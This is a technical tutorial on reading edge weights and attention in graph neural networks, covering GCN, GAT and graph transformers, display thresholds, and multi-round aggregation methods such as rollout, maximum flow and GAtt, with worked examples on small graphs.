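# Interpreting edge weights and attention in graph neural networks across message-passing rounds

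## What are edge weights and attention in a graph neural network?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges that join some pairs of them. Chemists use GNNs to predict the properties of molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. In a citation network, the nodes are papers, and an edge joins two papers when one cites the other. A GNN passes information along the edges for several rounds, and many designs multiply each piece of information by a number as it crosses an edge. These numbers are easy to extract from a trained network and draw as thick and thin lines. Whether the thick lines show the reasons for the network's answer depends on which numbers are drawn, because several different quantities are called "edge weights".

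### Nodes, states and rounds

Cora, a citation network that researchers often use as a test case, has 2,708 papers and 5,429 citation links. Each paper has 1,433 numbers that record the words in it, and the task is to predict which of seven topics it belongs to. We can work through a small part of such a network by hand. Suppose it has four papers, A, B, C and D, with edges A–B, A–C and B–D, and a graph neural network has to predict the topic of A.

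Every node has a state, which is a list of numbers. At the start the state of a paper is just its word data. In one round, every node receives a message from each of its neighbours, adds the messages up, and computes a new state from the total and its old state. In most networks a round is one layer. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight earlier models fit this scheme, and gave it the name message passing. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, write the update with the multiplying number set out separately, which is the convenient form here. With a sum as the way of combining messages, it reads

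$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \phi^{(l)}\Big(h_v^{(l)},\ \sum_{u \in N(v)} c_{uv}^{(l)}\,\psi^{(l)}\big(h_u^{(l)}, h_v^{(l)}\big)\Big)$$

Here $h_v^{(l)}$ is the state of node $v$ after $l$ rounds, and $N(v)$ is the set of nodes that send to $v$. The message function $\psi$ computes a message from the sender's state and, in some designs, the receiver's. The edge coefficient $c_{uv}$ multiplies the message from $u$ to $v$. The update function $\phi$ combines the sum of the weighted messages with the node's old state. Training adjusts the parameters of $\psi$ and $\phi$, which all nodes share. Some networks take a mean or a maximum instead of a sum. Gilmer and colleagues also let the message depend on features of the edge, such as the type of a chemical bond.

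After the last round, a classifier predicts the topic of paper A from A's final state. When the task is to predict a property of a whole molecule, a readout function first combines the final states of all its atoms.

### Where the edge coefficient comes from

In the Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN), every edge has a coefficient of 1. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, chose an unweighted sum because it preserves the number of neighbours of each kind, whereas a mean preserves only their proportions. The node's own state is multiplied by $1+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is fixed or learned.

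The graph convolutional network (GCN) takes its coefficients from the shape of the graph. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, first give every node a self-loop, an edge from the node to itself, and then set

$$c_{uv} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_u\,\tilde d_v}}$$

where $\tilde d$ is the number of edges at a node, with the self-loop counted once. In the four-paper graph A and B have $\tilde d = 3$, while C and D have $\tilde d = 2$. The coefficient from B to A is therefore 0.33 and the one from C to A is 0.41. C gets the larger number only because it has fewer links; the words in the papers play no part. The coefficients are the same in every round, and they are known before training begins. They also need not sum to one (those entering A come to about 1.08), so they are not shares of anything.

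Attention makes the coefficient depend on the node states. In the graph attention network (GAT) of Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, each edge first gets a raw score,

$$e_{uv} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(a^{\top}[W h_v \,\|\, W h_u]\big)$$

where $W$ is a learned matrix, $a$ is a learned vector, and $\|$ joins two lists end to end. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers alone and shrinks negative ones, in GAT to a fifth of their size. A function named softmax then turns the scores into attention weights:

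$$\alpha_{uv} = \frac{\exp(e_{uv})}{\sum_{k \in N(v)} \exp(e_{kv})}$$

The resulting weights are positive and sum to one over all edges entering $v$, including its self-loop. They depend only on the differences between scores, and an edge whose score is higher by 1 gets a weight about 2.7 times larger. If the edges entering A from B, A itself and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

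GATv2 keeps GAT's softmax but changes the score to $a^{\top}\mathrm{LeakyReLU}(W[h_v \,\|\, h_u])$. *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?* (Brody, Alon and Yahav, 2021) introduced this change because GAT's score ranks the possible senders in the same order for every receiving node.

Both designs compare a node only with its neighbours, whereas a graph transformer takes the softmax over all the nodes of the graph. The transformer is the architecture behind most language models, and Joshi (2025), in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, describes it as message passing on a graph in which every word fragment has an edge to every other. An early paper, *A Generalization of Transformer Networks to Graphs* (2020), applied the main parts of that design to arbitrary graphs. Each node computes a query vector $Q$ and a key vector $K$ from its state. The raw score is the product $Q_v^{\top}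 K_u$ of the receiver's query and the sender's key, in the notation of *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs* (El, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025). In a graph transformer, paper D can send a message directly to A although no edge joins them. If D also scores 2, B's weight falls from 0.67 to 0.40, even though B itself has not changed.

| Design | B to A | C to A | A to itself | D to A (no edge) |
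|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 1 | 1 | 1 + ε | none |
| GCN | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.33 | none |
| GAT or GATv2, with the scores above | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | none |
| Graph transformer, with the scores above | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

One intermediate design that El and colleagues trained lets every node attend to every other but adds a bonus to the score, equal to one divided by the number of edges on the shortest path between the two nodes. B would get a bonus of 1 and D a bonus of 0.5, so if their raw scores were equal, B's weight would be about 1.65 times D's.

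Most attention networks also run several attention mechanisms, called heads, in parallel in each round. Each head has its own learned parameters and so its own attention weights. GAT concatenates the heads' outputs, except in the last round, where it averages them. A network with two rounds and two heads per round produces four attention weights for every edge each time it runs. Drawing one line per edge means merging these weights or leaving some out.

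### Walks and the computation tree

D can affect A in a GAT even though they are not neighbours. In the first round, B receives D's message and updates its state. In the second round, B sends A this new state, which depends on D. After $L$ rounds of message passing, a node can draw on nodes up to $L$ edges away and no further. A graph transformer does not have this limit because its messages can pass between any two nodes in a single round.

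Information can also stay at a node for a round through a self-loop. GCN adds self-loops to the graph, and GAT includes each node in its own softmax. The networks of El and colleagues also add a node's old state to the weighted sum of messages, and no attention weight measures how much information passes that way.

A walk is one complete route through the rounds. Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, define it as an ordered sequence of edges that connect nodes in consecutive layers. Equivalently, as in *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026), it is a sequence of $L+1$ nodes, from the input layer to the last. With two rounds and self-loops, eight walks end at A:

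- through B: D→B→A, B→B→A and A→B→A
- through C: C→C→A and A→C→A
- through A itself: A→A→A, B→A→A and C→A→A

B's own words can reach A by two of these walks, B→B→A and B→A→A. Both cross the same edge, but in different rounds. Schnake and colleagues count this distinction as an advantage of walks, since a score for the edge alone cannot show whether the message crossed early or late.

The walks that end at a node together form its computation tree. In *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, Shin, Li and colleagues (2024) build this tree with the target node as the root. Each node's children are its neighbours and a copy of itself, and the tree is $L$ levels deep. For paper A, the first level holds A, B and C, and the second holds eight nodes, one for each walk. The edge from B to A appears twice, once for each round, while the edge from D to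 B appears once.

Shin and colleagues give an example from a two-round GAT with one head, trained on a synthetic benchmark about the spread of an infection. One edge appeared twice in the tree for a target node, with an attention weight of 0.9 in the first round and 0.25 in the second. So even with only one head, the edge did not have a single attention weight.

The trees grow quickly with each round. A paper in Cora has four neighbours on average, so it has five incoming edges including its self-loop. That gives about 25 walks after two rounds and over 3,000 after five, with more around heavily cited papers.

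### Four meanings of "edge weight"

Some graphs have weighted edges, such as a citation network that records how often one paper cites another. Kipf and Welling's GCN formula accepts weighted or unweighted graphs, but it normalizes the input weights before multiplying messages by them. To do this, it replaces the count of edges at each node with the sum of their weights. If edge A–B has a weight of 3 and the others have a weight of 1, the coefficient from B to A becomes 0.6. The coefficient from C to A falls from 0.41 to 0.32, even though the input weight of its edge hasn't changed. GAT's original scoring rule doesn't use input weights.

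An edge coefficient is the number the network applies to an edge in a given round. Attention weights are edge coefficients that the network computes from node states and normalises to sum to one. The network computes them in its ordinary operation, so anyone who wants to see them only has to save them.

An edge mask is usually a later addition. GNNExplainer, the method of Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, takes a network that has finished training and leaves its parameters alone. It attaches a score between 0 and 1 to every edge and multiplies the edges by these scores. Then it adjusts the scores step by step so that the network still gives its prediction a high probability, while penalties push the total down and push each score towards 0 or 1. A threshold removes the low scores, and what is left is the explanation. (Other methods instead keep a fixed number of edges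 with the highest scores, as *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (2024) describes.)

Masks and attention weights both consist of numbers between 0 and 1, but mask scores need not sum to one at a node, and the network made its original prediction without the mask. According to the survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), GNNExplainer optimises a separate mask for each input graph, PGExplainer trains a second model that predicts masks, and GraphMask produces one mask for every layer.

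An edge attribution is a score for how much an edge contributed to one particular output. Ying and colleagues object to using attention weights as explanations because the network computes a single set of weights, whichever node's prediction is being explained. In a two-round GAT on the four papers, the edge from D to B may have a weight of 0.9 and can affect the prediction of A's topic. But D is three edges from C, so its message can't reach C in two rounds, and a sound attribution for C's topic gives that edge a score of zero.

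Attributions can also be negative, when an edge counts against the predicted class, whereas attention weights are never negative. In practice, the categories overlap. Many people read mask scores as attributions, and many published comparisons use attention weights, averaged over the layers, as attributions too. Shin and colleagues call that averaging naive. They object to how the weights are combined, but they think attention explains these networks well when it is properly processed.

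### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes two ways an explanation can be good. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people. The paper is about language models, but its terms also apply to any score on a graph's edges.

Suppose a network has learned to ignore citations and sort papers by topic using only their own words. An attribution that gives zero to every citation edge is faithful to that network, though it may well disappoint a reader who expected some references to be marked as influential.

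Suppose a network predicts whether a compound causes mutations, and a picture explaining its prediction highlights a nitro group (one nitrogen atom and two oxygen atoms). The picture is plausible because chemists already associate nitro groups with mutations. Ying and colleagues cite GNNExplainer's recovery of such groups as evidence that it finds important structures. But the network might have relied on something else that tends to occur in the same molecules, such as a ring of carbon atoms. The picture would then be just as convincing, but wrong about what the network used.

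Plausibility and faithfulness need different tests. To test plausibility, researchers check whether the high-scoring edges match a structure that someone has marked as correct. To test faithfulness, they usually remove edges and measure how much the output changes. Because the tests differ, Di Mauro and colleagues treat the two kinds of result separately. A match with the marked structure is good evidence about the network only if there is independent reason to think the network used that structure.

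## How are edge weights drawn, and what does a threshold do to the drawing?

A drawing of an attention network must either show every edge's weight in each round or omit some of the weights. On a large graph, it must also omit most of the edges. These choices affect which routes a reader can follow, as a path of three nodes shows.

Suppose nodes a, b and c form the path a–b–c, and a network with two rounds of attention gives b and c these incoming weights:

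| Message | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a to b | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| b to itself | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| c to b | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| b to c | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| c to itself | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The weights entering b sum to one in each round, and so do those entering c. Node a also has incoming weights, but nothing it receives can reach c in two rounds. In round 1, b takes most of its input from a, and c takes most from b. In round 2, both nodes mostly keep their own states.

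### The graph redrawn for each round

The most direct display repeats the graph once per round and draws each line with a width proportional to its weight. For the path, the first drawing has thick lines from a to b and from b to c. The second has thick loops at b and c and thin lines between the nodes. Leaving out self-loops to save space makes the second drawing look almost empty, because 80% of the weight entering b and c in that round is on the loops.

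Information from a reaches c by crossing a→b in round 1 and b→c in round 2. A reader has to find the first edge in one picture and the second in the next. That is easy with three nodes, but slow with thirty nodes and six rounds.

Swanson, Trivedi and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning for Automated Classification and Characterization of Amorphous Materials*, drew the attention weights from a single round. Their network classified simulated mixtures of two types of particle as liquids or glasses. Each pair of neighbouring particles had two edges, one in each direction. In the drawings, a green line joins each pair, and its width is proportional to the attention weight in the last round that used attention.

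Swanson and colleagues drew only the larger of the two weights on each pair, so a line doesn't show which direction had the larger weight. In round 1 of the path, the same rule would give b–c a width of 0.6, and the drawing wouldn't show that c→b had only 0.1. Some of their lines are barely visible, so line width can act as a rough threshold before anyone has chosen one.

In *Invariant-Based Weight Sharing for Message Passing*, Seiffarth (2026) drew each layer of a network named ShareGNN separately. ShareGNN learns one weight for each combination of two node labels and the distance between the nodes, and uses it for every pair that fits, instead of computing attention. Because these weights can be negative, Seiffarth's drawing of one molecule shows positive weights in red and negative ones in blue, with thicker lines for larger absolute values.

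Training did not produce everything these drawings show. One set shows rings of 16 nodes, with lines between nodes eight steps apart in the first layer and four steps apart in the second. Seiffarth designed the task around those two distances and allowed the network to use no others, so training determined only the weights on the lines. On the real-world datasets, all the message weights start at 0.001, and a weight that applies only to pairs in the test graphs stays at that value. A faint line may therefore show either a weight that training never changed or one that training made small.

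### Heatmaps

A heatmap replaces the lines with a grid. Each row is a receiving node, each column is a sending node, and the shade of a cell gives the weight. Because no lines overlap, heatmaps are practical for graph transformers, where every pair of nodes has a weight. On Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers, a graph transformer fills about 7.3 million cells in one round. In a GAT on the same graph, fewer than 0.2% of the cells could hold a weight, because the others stand for pairs of papers with no citation between them.

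Routes are harder to follow in a grid. To trace information from a through b to c, a reader has to find 0.7 at column a, row b in the round 1 heatmap, then 0.2 at column b, row c in the round 2 heatmap. Nothing in the heatmaps marks these two cells as part of the same route.

The order of the nodes also affects how a heatmap looks. Nodes that exchange heavy messages form a dark block if they are next to each other in the list, and a different order scatters that block. Two patterns survive any reordering, as long as rows and columns change together. A diagonal line means that nodes attend to themselves, and a full vertical line means that all nodes attend to the same sender. El and colleagues looked for these two patterns in heatmaps they had reduced to two colours, with white where the attention passed a threshold and black elsewhere.

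A heatmap can also compare the input graph's nodes with nodes that the model adds. *Attentional Multilabel Learning over Graphs* (Do, Tran and colleagues, 2018) presents GAML, a network that predicts which of nine types of cancer a molecule acts against. GAML adds one node for each cancer, and these label nodes use attention to collect information from the atoms. For each of four molecules, the paper stacks six heatmaps, one per layer, with darker cells where a label gave an atom more weight. The heatmaps show which atoms the labels drew on in each round, but they can't show how information reached those atoms, because atoms exchange messages by plain averaging, without attention.

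This matters more in later rounds, when an atom's state also contains information about its surroundings. In one molecule, the heaviest weights are on an oxygen–nitrogen group in layer 2 and on two nitrogens and a carbon in layer 3, so the dark cells in the heatmap jump from one place to another. Do and colleagues then drew the same weights on the molecule. For each layer, they highlighted the three highest-scoring atoms and everything within reach, which at layer 3 means within three bonds. The change looks smooth in this drawing because all three new regions contain the old oxygen–nitrogen group. The researchers compare this to a person keeping an old concept as part of a new one.

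The display accounts for some of that smoothness. The highlighted regions grow by one bond per layer, and the molecules in this dataset have about 28 atoms on average. By the last layer, one carbon's region covers the whole molecule. In a molecule that small, regions from successive layers will often overlap even if the attention has moved somewhere unrelated. The highlighting also marks everything that could have reached an atom, however little of it the atom's state retained.

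### Computation trees

Drawing the computation tree of a single node shows the routes explicitly. With c at the root, the first level holds b (0.2) and c itself (0.8), with the weights from round 2 in parentheses. At the next level, b has the children a (0.7), b (0.2) and c (0.1), and c has the children b (0.6) and c (0.4), with the weights from round 1. If colour stands for weight, the route from a to c is a strongly coloured edge followed by a pale one, and the reader can see that the two edges connect.

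The drawback is that nodes repeat. Node b appears three times in this small tree, so a reader who wants to know how much b contributed has to combine its copies. Each tree also covers only one target, so Cora would need 2,708 of them. Because the trees grow so quickly with each round, they work best for checking one prediction of a shallow network.

### Plots against distance

A drawing can leave out individual edges when the question is how far messages travel. El and colleagues plotted attention weights separately for pairs of nodes that are neighbours in the input graph and pairs that are not. For networks with one layer and one head, they also broke the weights down by the number of edges on the shortest path between the two nodes.

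These plots fit on a page whatever the size of the graph, but they no longer show which nodes exchanged messages. They also look different depending on whether they show averages or totals. Suppose a graph transformer on Cora gave every paper the same weight, 1/2,708. A plot of average weight against distance would be flat. A plot of totals would show a paper with four neighbours giving them only 0.15% of its attention, while 99.8% went to papers with no citation link to it. Both plots would be correct, but a reader could conclude from the first that distance makes no difference and from the second that almost all attention is long-range.

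### Fixed cut-offs and the bias from degree

Line drawings and two-colour heatmaps usually need a rule for which edges to keep. The simplest is a fixed cut-off, which keeps every edge with a weight above a chosen number. This treats nodes unequally because the attention weights into each node sum to 1. Leaving self-loops aside, a node that weights its neighbours equally gives each one 0.1 if it has ten and 0.5 if it has two. A cut-off of 0.3 therefore removes every edge into the node with ten neighbours and keeps both edges into the node with two. The node with ten neighbours then looks isolated, although it received the same total weight.

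One correction is to multiply each weight by the number of edges entering the node, so that a score of 1 means an equal share. All twelve edges in the example then score 1. If one of the ten neighbours had a weight of 0.25 instead, its edge would score 2.5 and stand out, whereas the fixed cut-off would still remove it. The corrected score compares a neighbour's weight with an equal share, so a neighbour can score high while supplying only a quarter of the input, as this one does.

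In a GCN on an unweighted graph, each edge's coefficient depends only on how many edges its two nodes have, so a thresholded drawing shows only which edges join nodes with few edges.

The size of the graph can cause a similar bias. As Swanson and colleagues write the formula for their network, the softmax runs over all the edges of the graph instead of the edges entering one particle. They trained the network on windows of about 173 particles and also applied it to windows of about 389. The larger windows have more than twice as many edges, but the weights still add up to the same total, so the average weight is less than half as large and the two sizes need different cut-offs.

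Swanson and colleagues used a fixed cut-off to decide which edges counted as "high attention". They then counted the separate groups of particles that these edges formed, the high-attention edges between two B particles, and the A particles with no high-attention edge. Raising the cut-off can only lower the second count and raise the third, but the first could go either way. Glasses and liquids differed significantly on all three counts, which is good evidence of a difference at that cut-off. Repeating the counts at several cut-offs would show whether the difference depends on the one chosen.

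As a check that needs no cut-off, they linked each B particle to its two nearest neighbours, ignoring the network's weights, and made the same three counts. All three changed with temperature, and the rate of change shifted at the point where the liquid becomes a glass. The counts therefore describe something real about the material, whatever the right cut-off for the attention weights is.

### Keeping the top k, or matching the input graph

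Another approach is to fix the number of edges, which then determines the cut-off. Seiffarth's drawings of the ring task show all the weights of a layer in one column and only the largest by absolute value in another, headed "Top 3". The paper's text gives the number as three, but the caption gives it as five. Counting each direction separately, a ring of 16 nodes has 16 pairs at a distance of eight and 32 at a distance of four. Keeping the same number of edges therefore shows a larger share of the first layer than of the second.

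Ties are a further difficulty in ShareGNN, because many pairs of nodes share the same weight. In ethylene, which has two carbon atoms and four hydrogens, each hydrogen is two bonds away from the far carbon, so the four messages from a hydrogen to its far carbon have equal weights. If that weight is the largest in the molecule, a rule that draws only the three largest weights must either drop one of the four arbitrarily or draw more than three lines.

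Ranking by absolute value can also remove every negative weight. If the weights are 5, 4, 3 and −2, the top three are all positive, and the drawing shows no opposing effect. In the molecule drawing mentioned above, Seiffarth avoided this by keeping the three largest positive weights and the three most negative ones.

It also matters whether k applies to the whole graph or to each node. The earlier example, with ten equal neighbours at one node and two at another, comes out differently under each rule:

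| Rule | Edges kept into the node with ten neighbours | Edges kept into the node with two |
|---|---|---|
| Weight above 0.3 | 0 | 2 |
| Two heaviest in the graph | 0 | 2 |
| Two heaviest at each node | 2, picked arbitrarily | 2 |
| At least an equal share | 10 | 2 |

The cut-off can also be set so that the drawing has as many edges as the input graph. This helps show whether a network's attention follows the graph, because the two drawings then differ only in which edges they contain. In one round of a GAT, only the input edges and any self-loops have weights, so the rule keeps every input edge unless a self-loop displaces it. The rule is useful for graph transformers and for scores that combine several rounds.

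Choosing a threshold to match the graph's number of edges fills the drawing with arrows even when the weights barely differ. The version of Cora that El and colleagues used has 10,556 edges, counting each direction separately. If a graph transformer spread its attention almost evenly over that graph, the rule would still draw about 10,600 arrows, selected by tiny differences between weights. A single node that receives many large weights can also leave fewer arrows for the others. If all 2,707 other papers gave one paper a large weight, those arrows would make up about a quarter of the drawing.

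### What a cut-off does to a route

On the path a–b–c, a cut-off of 0.5 keeps a→b and b→c in round 1, but only the self-loops at b and c in round 2. The only route from a to c needs b→c in round 2, where its weight is 0.2, so the thresholded drawing shows no way for a to affect c. Yet the network passes information from a to c every time it runs.

Merging the two rounds into one picture does not repair this. If the picture keeps every edge that passes the cut-off in at least one round, it has arrows from a to b and from b to c, which appear to form a route. But both arrows come from round 1, and all messages in a round travel at the same time, so the message b sends to c in that round contains nothing from a. The merged picture happens to be right that a can reach c, but the heavy message from b to c is not the one that carries a's information.

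Keeping only the heaviest edge at each node gives the same result as the cut-off of 0.5. Keeping the two heaviest at each node preserves the route, because c has only two incoming edges. Lowering the cut-off to just under 0.2 also preserves it, but the drawing then keeps seven of the ten weights in the table and is hardly simpler. If the drawing is interactive, a reader could move the cut-off to find the value at which a route breaks. If it is printed, the author should state the cut-off and describe what happens on either side of it.

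### A threshold inside the model

All of these thresholds apply after the network has finished running, so they change only the drawing. An edge with a weight of 0.1 still carries its message when the drawing omits it. For the node with ten equal neighbours, the omitted edges carried every message it received.

Some networks apply a threshold while they compute. In *Persistent Tri-State Message Passing*, Choi, Choi and Kim (2026) describe one in which each edge can add its message, subtract it or stay inactive. The network draws this role at random from learned probabilities and keeps it for all the layers that use these roles. In each of those layers it also computes a score $s$ from the current states of the two nodes, and turns the score into a weight:

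$$u = \max(|s| - 0.05,\ 0)$$

A score of 0.30 gives a weight of 0.25, a score of 0.06 gives 0.01, and a score of 0.04 gives exactly zero. An edge with a weight of zero transmits nothing in that layer, so leaving it out of a drawing of the layer is accurate. A display threshold never guarantees this accuracy.

Choi and colleagues compared this network with a version that had the same scorer but a threshold of zero. The positive threshold gave higher average accuracy on all five graphs, by 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points, though the smaller gains are within the variation between runs. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of silencing weak edges, because the formula also lowers every other weight by up to 0.05.

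Even here, one drawing would not cover the whole prediction. The network averages its output over five random draws of the roles, so an edge that is inactive in one draw may carry a message in another. On most of the graphs, a two-layer GAT also processes the data before the thresholded layers, so an edge with a weight of zero in every thresholded layer may already have carried a message in the GAT.

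## How can attention from several rounds be combined into one score?

Researchers have used four main methods to combine the weights from several rounds into one number per edge or per pair of nodes, and the results can differ a great deal. We can work through all four by hand on the path a–b–c from the previous section, with c as the target. In round 1, b weights a by 0.7, itself by 0.2 and c by 0.1, while c weights b by 0.6 and itself by 0.4. In round 2, c weights b by 0.2 and itself by 0.8.

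### Averaging over rounds

The simplest rule averages an edge's weights over all the rounds, and over the heads if there are several. Shin and colleagues call this naive averaging. The edge from a to b, with weights of 0.7 and 0.1, and the edge from b to c, with weights of 0.6 and 0.2, both score 0.4.

For target c, the average includes an irrelevant weight, the 0.1 on a→b in round 2, which multiplies a message that reaches b after b has sent its last message to c. The average also ignores the order of the rounds. If the two rounds swapped their weights, both edges would still score 0.4, but the weights along the route from a to c would be 0.1 and 0.6 instead of 0.7 and 0.2.

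### The attention product

The attention product multiplies the weights along each route, then adds the results for all routes with the same start and end. In round 1, a supplies 0.7 of b's input, and in round 2, b supplies 0.2 of c's, so the route from a to c scores 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The two routes from b to c add up to 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52, and the two from c back to itself add up to 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.34. The three scores sum to one because the weights entering each node sum to one in each round.

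Matrix multiplication does this for all pairs of nodes at once. Let $A_m$ be the grid of weights in round $m$, with a row for each receiving node and a column for each sending node. The attention product for $L$ rounds is

$$P = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

and the entry in row c, column a is the score of a for target c. El and colleagues build their "attention graphs" this way. They average the heads within each round before multiplying. Algebraically, that equals the average over every possible pairing of a head in one round with a head in the next, so it assumes that each head draws equally on the output of every earlier head. The matrices that a network learns for its heads need not work like that.

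The product is exact in the special case where every message is the sender's state and every update only adds the weighted messages. The final state of c is then 0.14 times a's initial state, plus 0.52 times b's, plus 0.34 times its own. In a real network the product is an estimate, and its accuracy depends on how far the network departs from this case.

### Rollout and the residual connection

The attention product leaves out residual connections, by which many networks add a node's old state to the weighted sum of messages. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a correction for language models. If $V$ holds the states and $W$ the attention weights, a round with a residual connection computes $V + WV$, which equals $(W + I)V$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Rescaling so that the weights again sum to one gives

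$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

Multiplying these adjusted matrices across the rounds gives attention rollout. If the network on the path had residual connections, c's rollout scores would be 0.035 from a, 0.33 from b and 0.635 from itself. The score from a is a quarter of its former value because the only route from a to c crosses two edges between different nodes, and the correction halves the weight of each.

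The equal split is a convention. If the values in the old state are much larger than those in the weighted messages, the old state makes up much more than half of the new one, and rollout overstates how much comes from other nodes. The correction also depends on the design, because a GAT without a residual connection already has a self-loop inside its softmax, and adding the identity matrix would count the retained state twice.

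El and colleagues leave out the identity matrix, although their networks have residual connections. The omission matters most where a graph has no self-loops and nodes attend only to their neighbours. On such a path a–b–c, every route in the product must change nodes in both rounds, so the product would give c input from a and from itself but none from b, its only neighbour. In the network, however, b keeps its own state through the residual connection in round 1 and sends it to c in round 2.

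### Maximum flow

Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as capacities. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* describes a network with one column of nodes for the input, another for the states after each layer, and edges from each column to the next. For the path, this gives three columns, each containing a, b and c. The score of a for target c is the largest amount that can flow from a in the first column to c in the last. No edge may carry more than its weight, and every node in between must pass on exactly what it receives.

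The maximum flow from a is 0.2, because its only route has capacities of 0.7 and 0.2. The maximum flow from b is 0.8, with 0.2 passing through b and 0.6 through c. The maximum flow from c is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. These scores add up to 1.5, so they are not shares of c's input.

With three or more rounds, routes from one source can overlap. Suppose two routes end with the same edge, which has a weight of 0.2, and all their other edges have larger weights. Each route could carry 0.2 alone, but together they still carry only 0.2. An algorithm therefore has to find the best way to divide the flow, which is slow on large graphs. Under Abnar and Zuidema's bounds, doubling the number of nodes multiplies the worst-case running time by sixteen for attention flow and by four for rollout.

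Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, objects that maximum flow scores a route by its narrowest edge, and so measures how much could pass along the route instead of how much arrives. For example, if the weight of a→b in round 1 fell from 0.7 to 0.2, the flow from a to c would stay at 0.2, while the attention product would fall from 0.14 to 0.04. Oskin adds that capacities can't be negative, so maximum flow can't represent contributions that count against an answer. Oskin also argues that a sum over paths can handle overlapping paths if the quantity is locally linear, because contributions along different paths add.

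Abnar and Zuidema saw the looseness of maximum flow as an advantage. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a sentence's missing verb should be singular or plural. Then they blanked out each word in turn and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They compared these changes with the attention scores using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two lists rank their items in the same order and near 0 when the orders are unrelated. At the last layer, the correlation was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The correlations with gradients (how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each word) were 0.46 for raw attention, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow. On a second model, a sentiment classifier, no method got above 0.14 against gradients. Combining the layers clearly helped on the verb task, but the advantage of flow over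 rollout is small and depends on the measure.

Both methods did much worse in a more recent test. In *RIFT*, Jin, Dong and Li (2026) studied four language models in which each token (a word or piece of a word) can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. They replaced selected tokens in 576 prompts and compared the effect on the answer with several attention scores. For rollout and flow, the average correlation was at most 0.37 on all nine datasets. In 383 of the 384 prompts for one family of models, flow ranked the tokens from earliest to latest.

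Jin and colleagues explain this by counting routes. In a 28-layer model of this type, the token just before the answer position has 28 routes to that position, while a token 100 places back has about 3 × 10²⁷. A score that adds up all the routes will therefore favour early tokens, whatever they contain. Abnar and Zuidema had warned of this bias, and their own model avoided it by letting every word attend to every other.

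The same experiments also bear on Oskin's objection. Jin and colleagues tried a score called the widest path, which finds the single best route from a token to the answer and takes the weight of its bottleneck, the lowest-weight edge. This score reached correlations of 0.48 to 0.63. In these models, then, adding up the routes hurt the correlations more than scoring routes by their bottlenecks did.

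How far this carries over to graphs is uncertain. A graph transformer without a mask gives every node the same number of walks to a target, so the bias cannot arise in that form. In a GAT, some nodes have many walks to the target and others have one. But most GATs have only two or three rounds, and the bias that Jin and colleagues found in rollout took many layers to build up. When they used only the first two layers of their models, rollout favoured the tokens nearest the answer.

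### GAtt

The attention product and maximum flow each assign a score to a pair of nodes, but a drawing of the input graph needs a score for each edge. GAtt, the method of Shin and colleagues, computes edge scores from the computation tree of a chosen target node. Wherever an edge appears in the tree, GAtt multiplies its weight there by all the weights on the path to the root. The edge's score is the sum of these products.

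In the tree for c, the edge b→c appears twice. In round 2 it leads straight into the root, so its weight of 0.2 counts in full. In round 1 its weight is 0.6, but the message then passes through c's self-loop, which has a weight of 0.8, so this appearance contributes 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The total is 0.68. The edge a→b appears only in round 1 and scores 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. Its round 2 weight of 0.1 doesn't count because it isn't in the tree.

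Building a tree for every target would be slow, but the products of weights on the way to the root are entries of a matrix product. For target $t$, the score of the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

$$\phi^{t}_{uv} = \sum_{m=1}^{L} \big[A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_{m+1}\big]_{tv}\,\big[A_m\big]_{vu}$$

The first factor is the attention product of all later rounds, which estimates how much of $v$'s state after round $m$ ends up in $t$. The second is the weight of the edge in round $m$. The last round has no later rounds, so the identity matrix replaces the product and only edges into the target count.

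Shin and colleagues work through the edge mentioned earlier from their infection benchmark, which has a weight of 0.9 in the first round and 0.25 in the second. The target's self-loop in the second round also has a weight of 0.25. GAtt gives the edge

$$0.25 + 0.25 \times 0.9 = 0.475$$

whereas averaging gives 0.575. The large weight of 0.9 counts for little because the target keeps only a quarter of its own state in the second round.

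GAtt addresses the complaint that attention provides only one set of weights for all predictions, because each target has its own tree and scores. It is also closely related to the attention product. Summing only the first-round terms over the edges that leave a node gives that node's entry in the product. For b, these terms are 0.48 from b→c and 0.04 from its self-loop, which add up to the 0.52 found above.

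GAtt scores for any one target add up to the number of rounds, so they are not shares, and a single edge can score above 1. On the path, the self-loop at c scores 1.12 out of a total of 2, so a drawing without self-loops would leave out more than half of the total.

The table compares each rule's score with the score it would give if every node weighted its incoming edges equally, so that each edge into b had weight 1/3 and each edge into c had weight 1/2.

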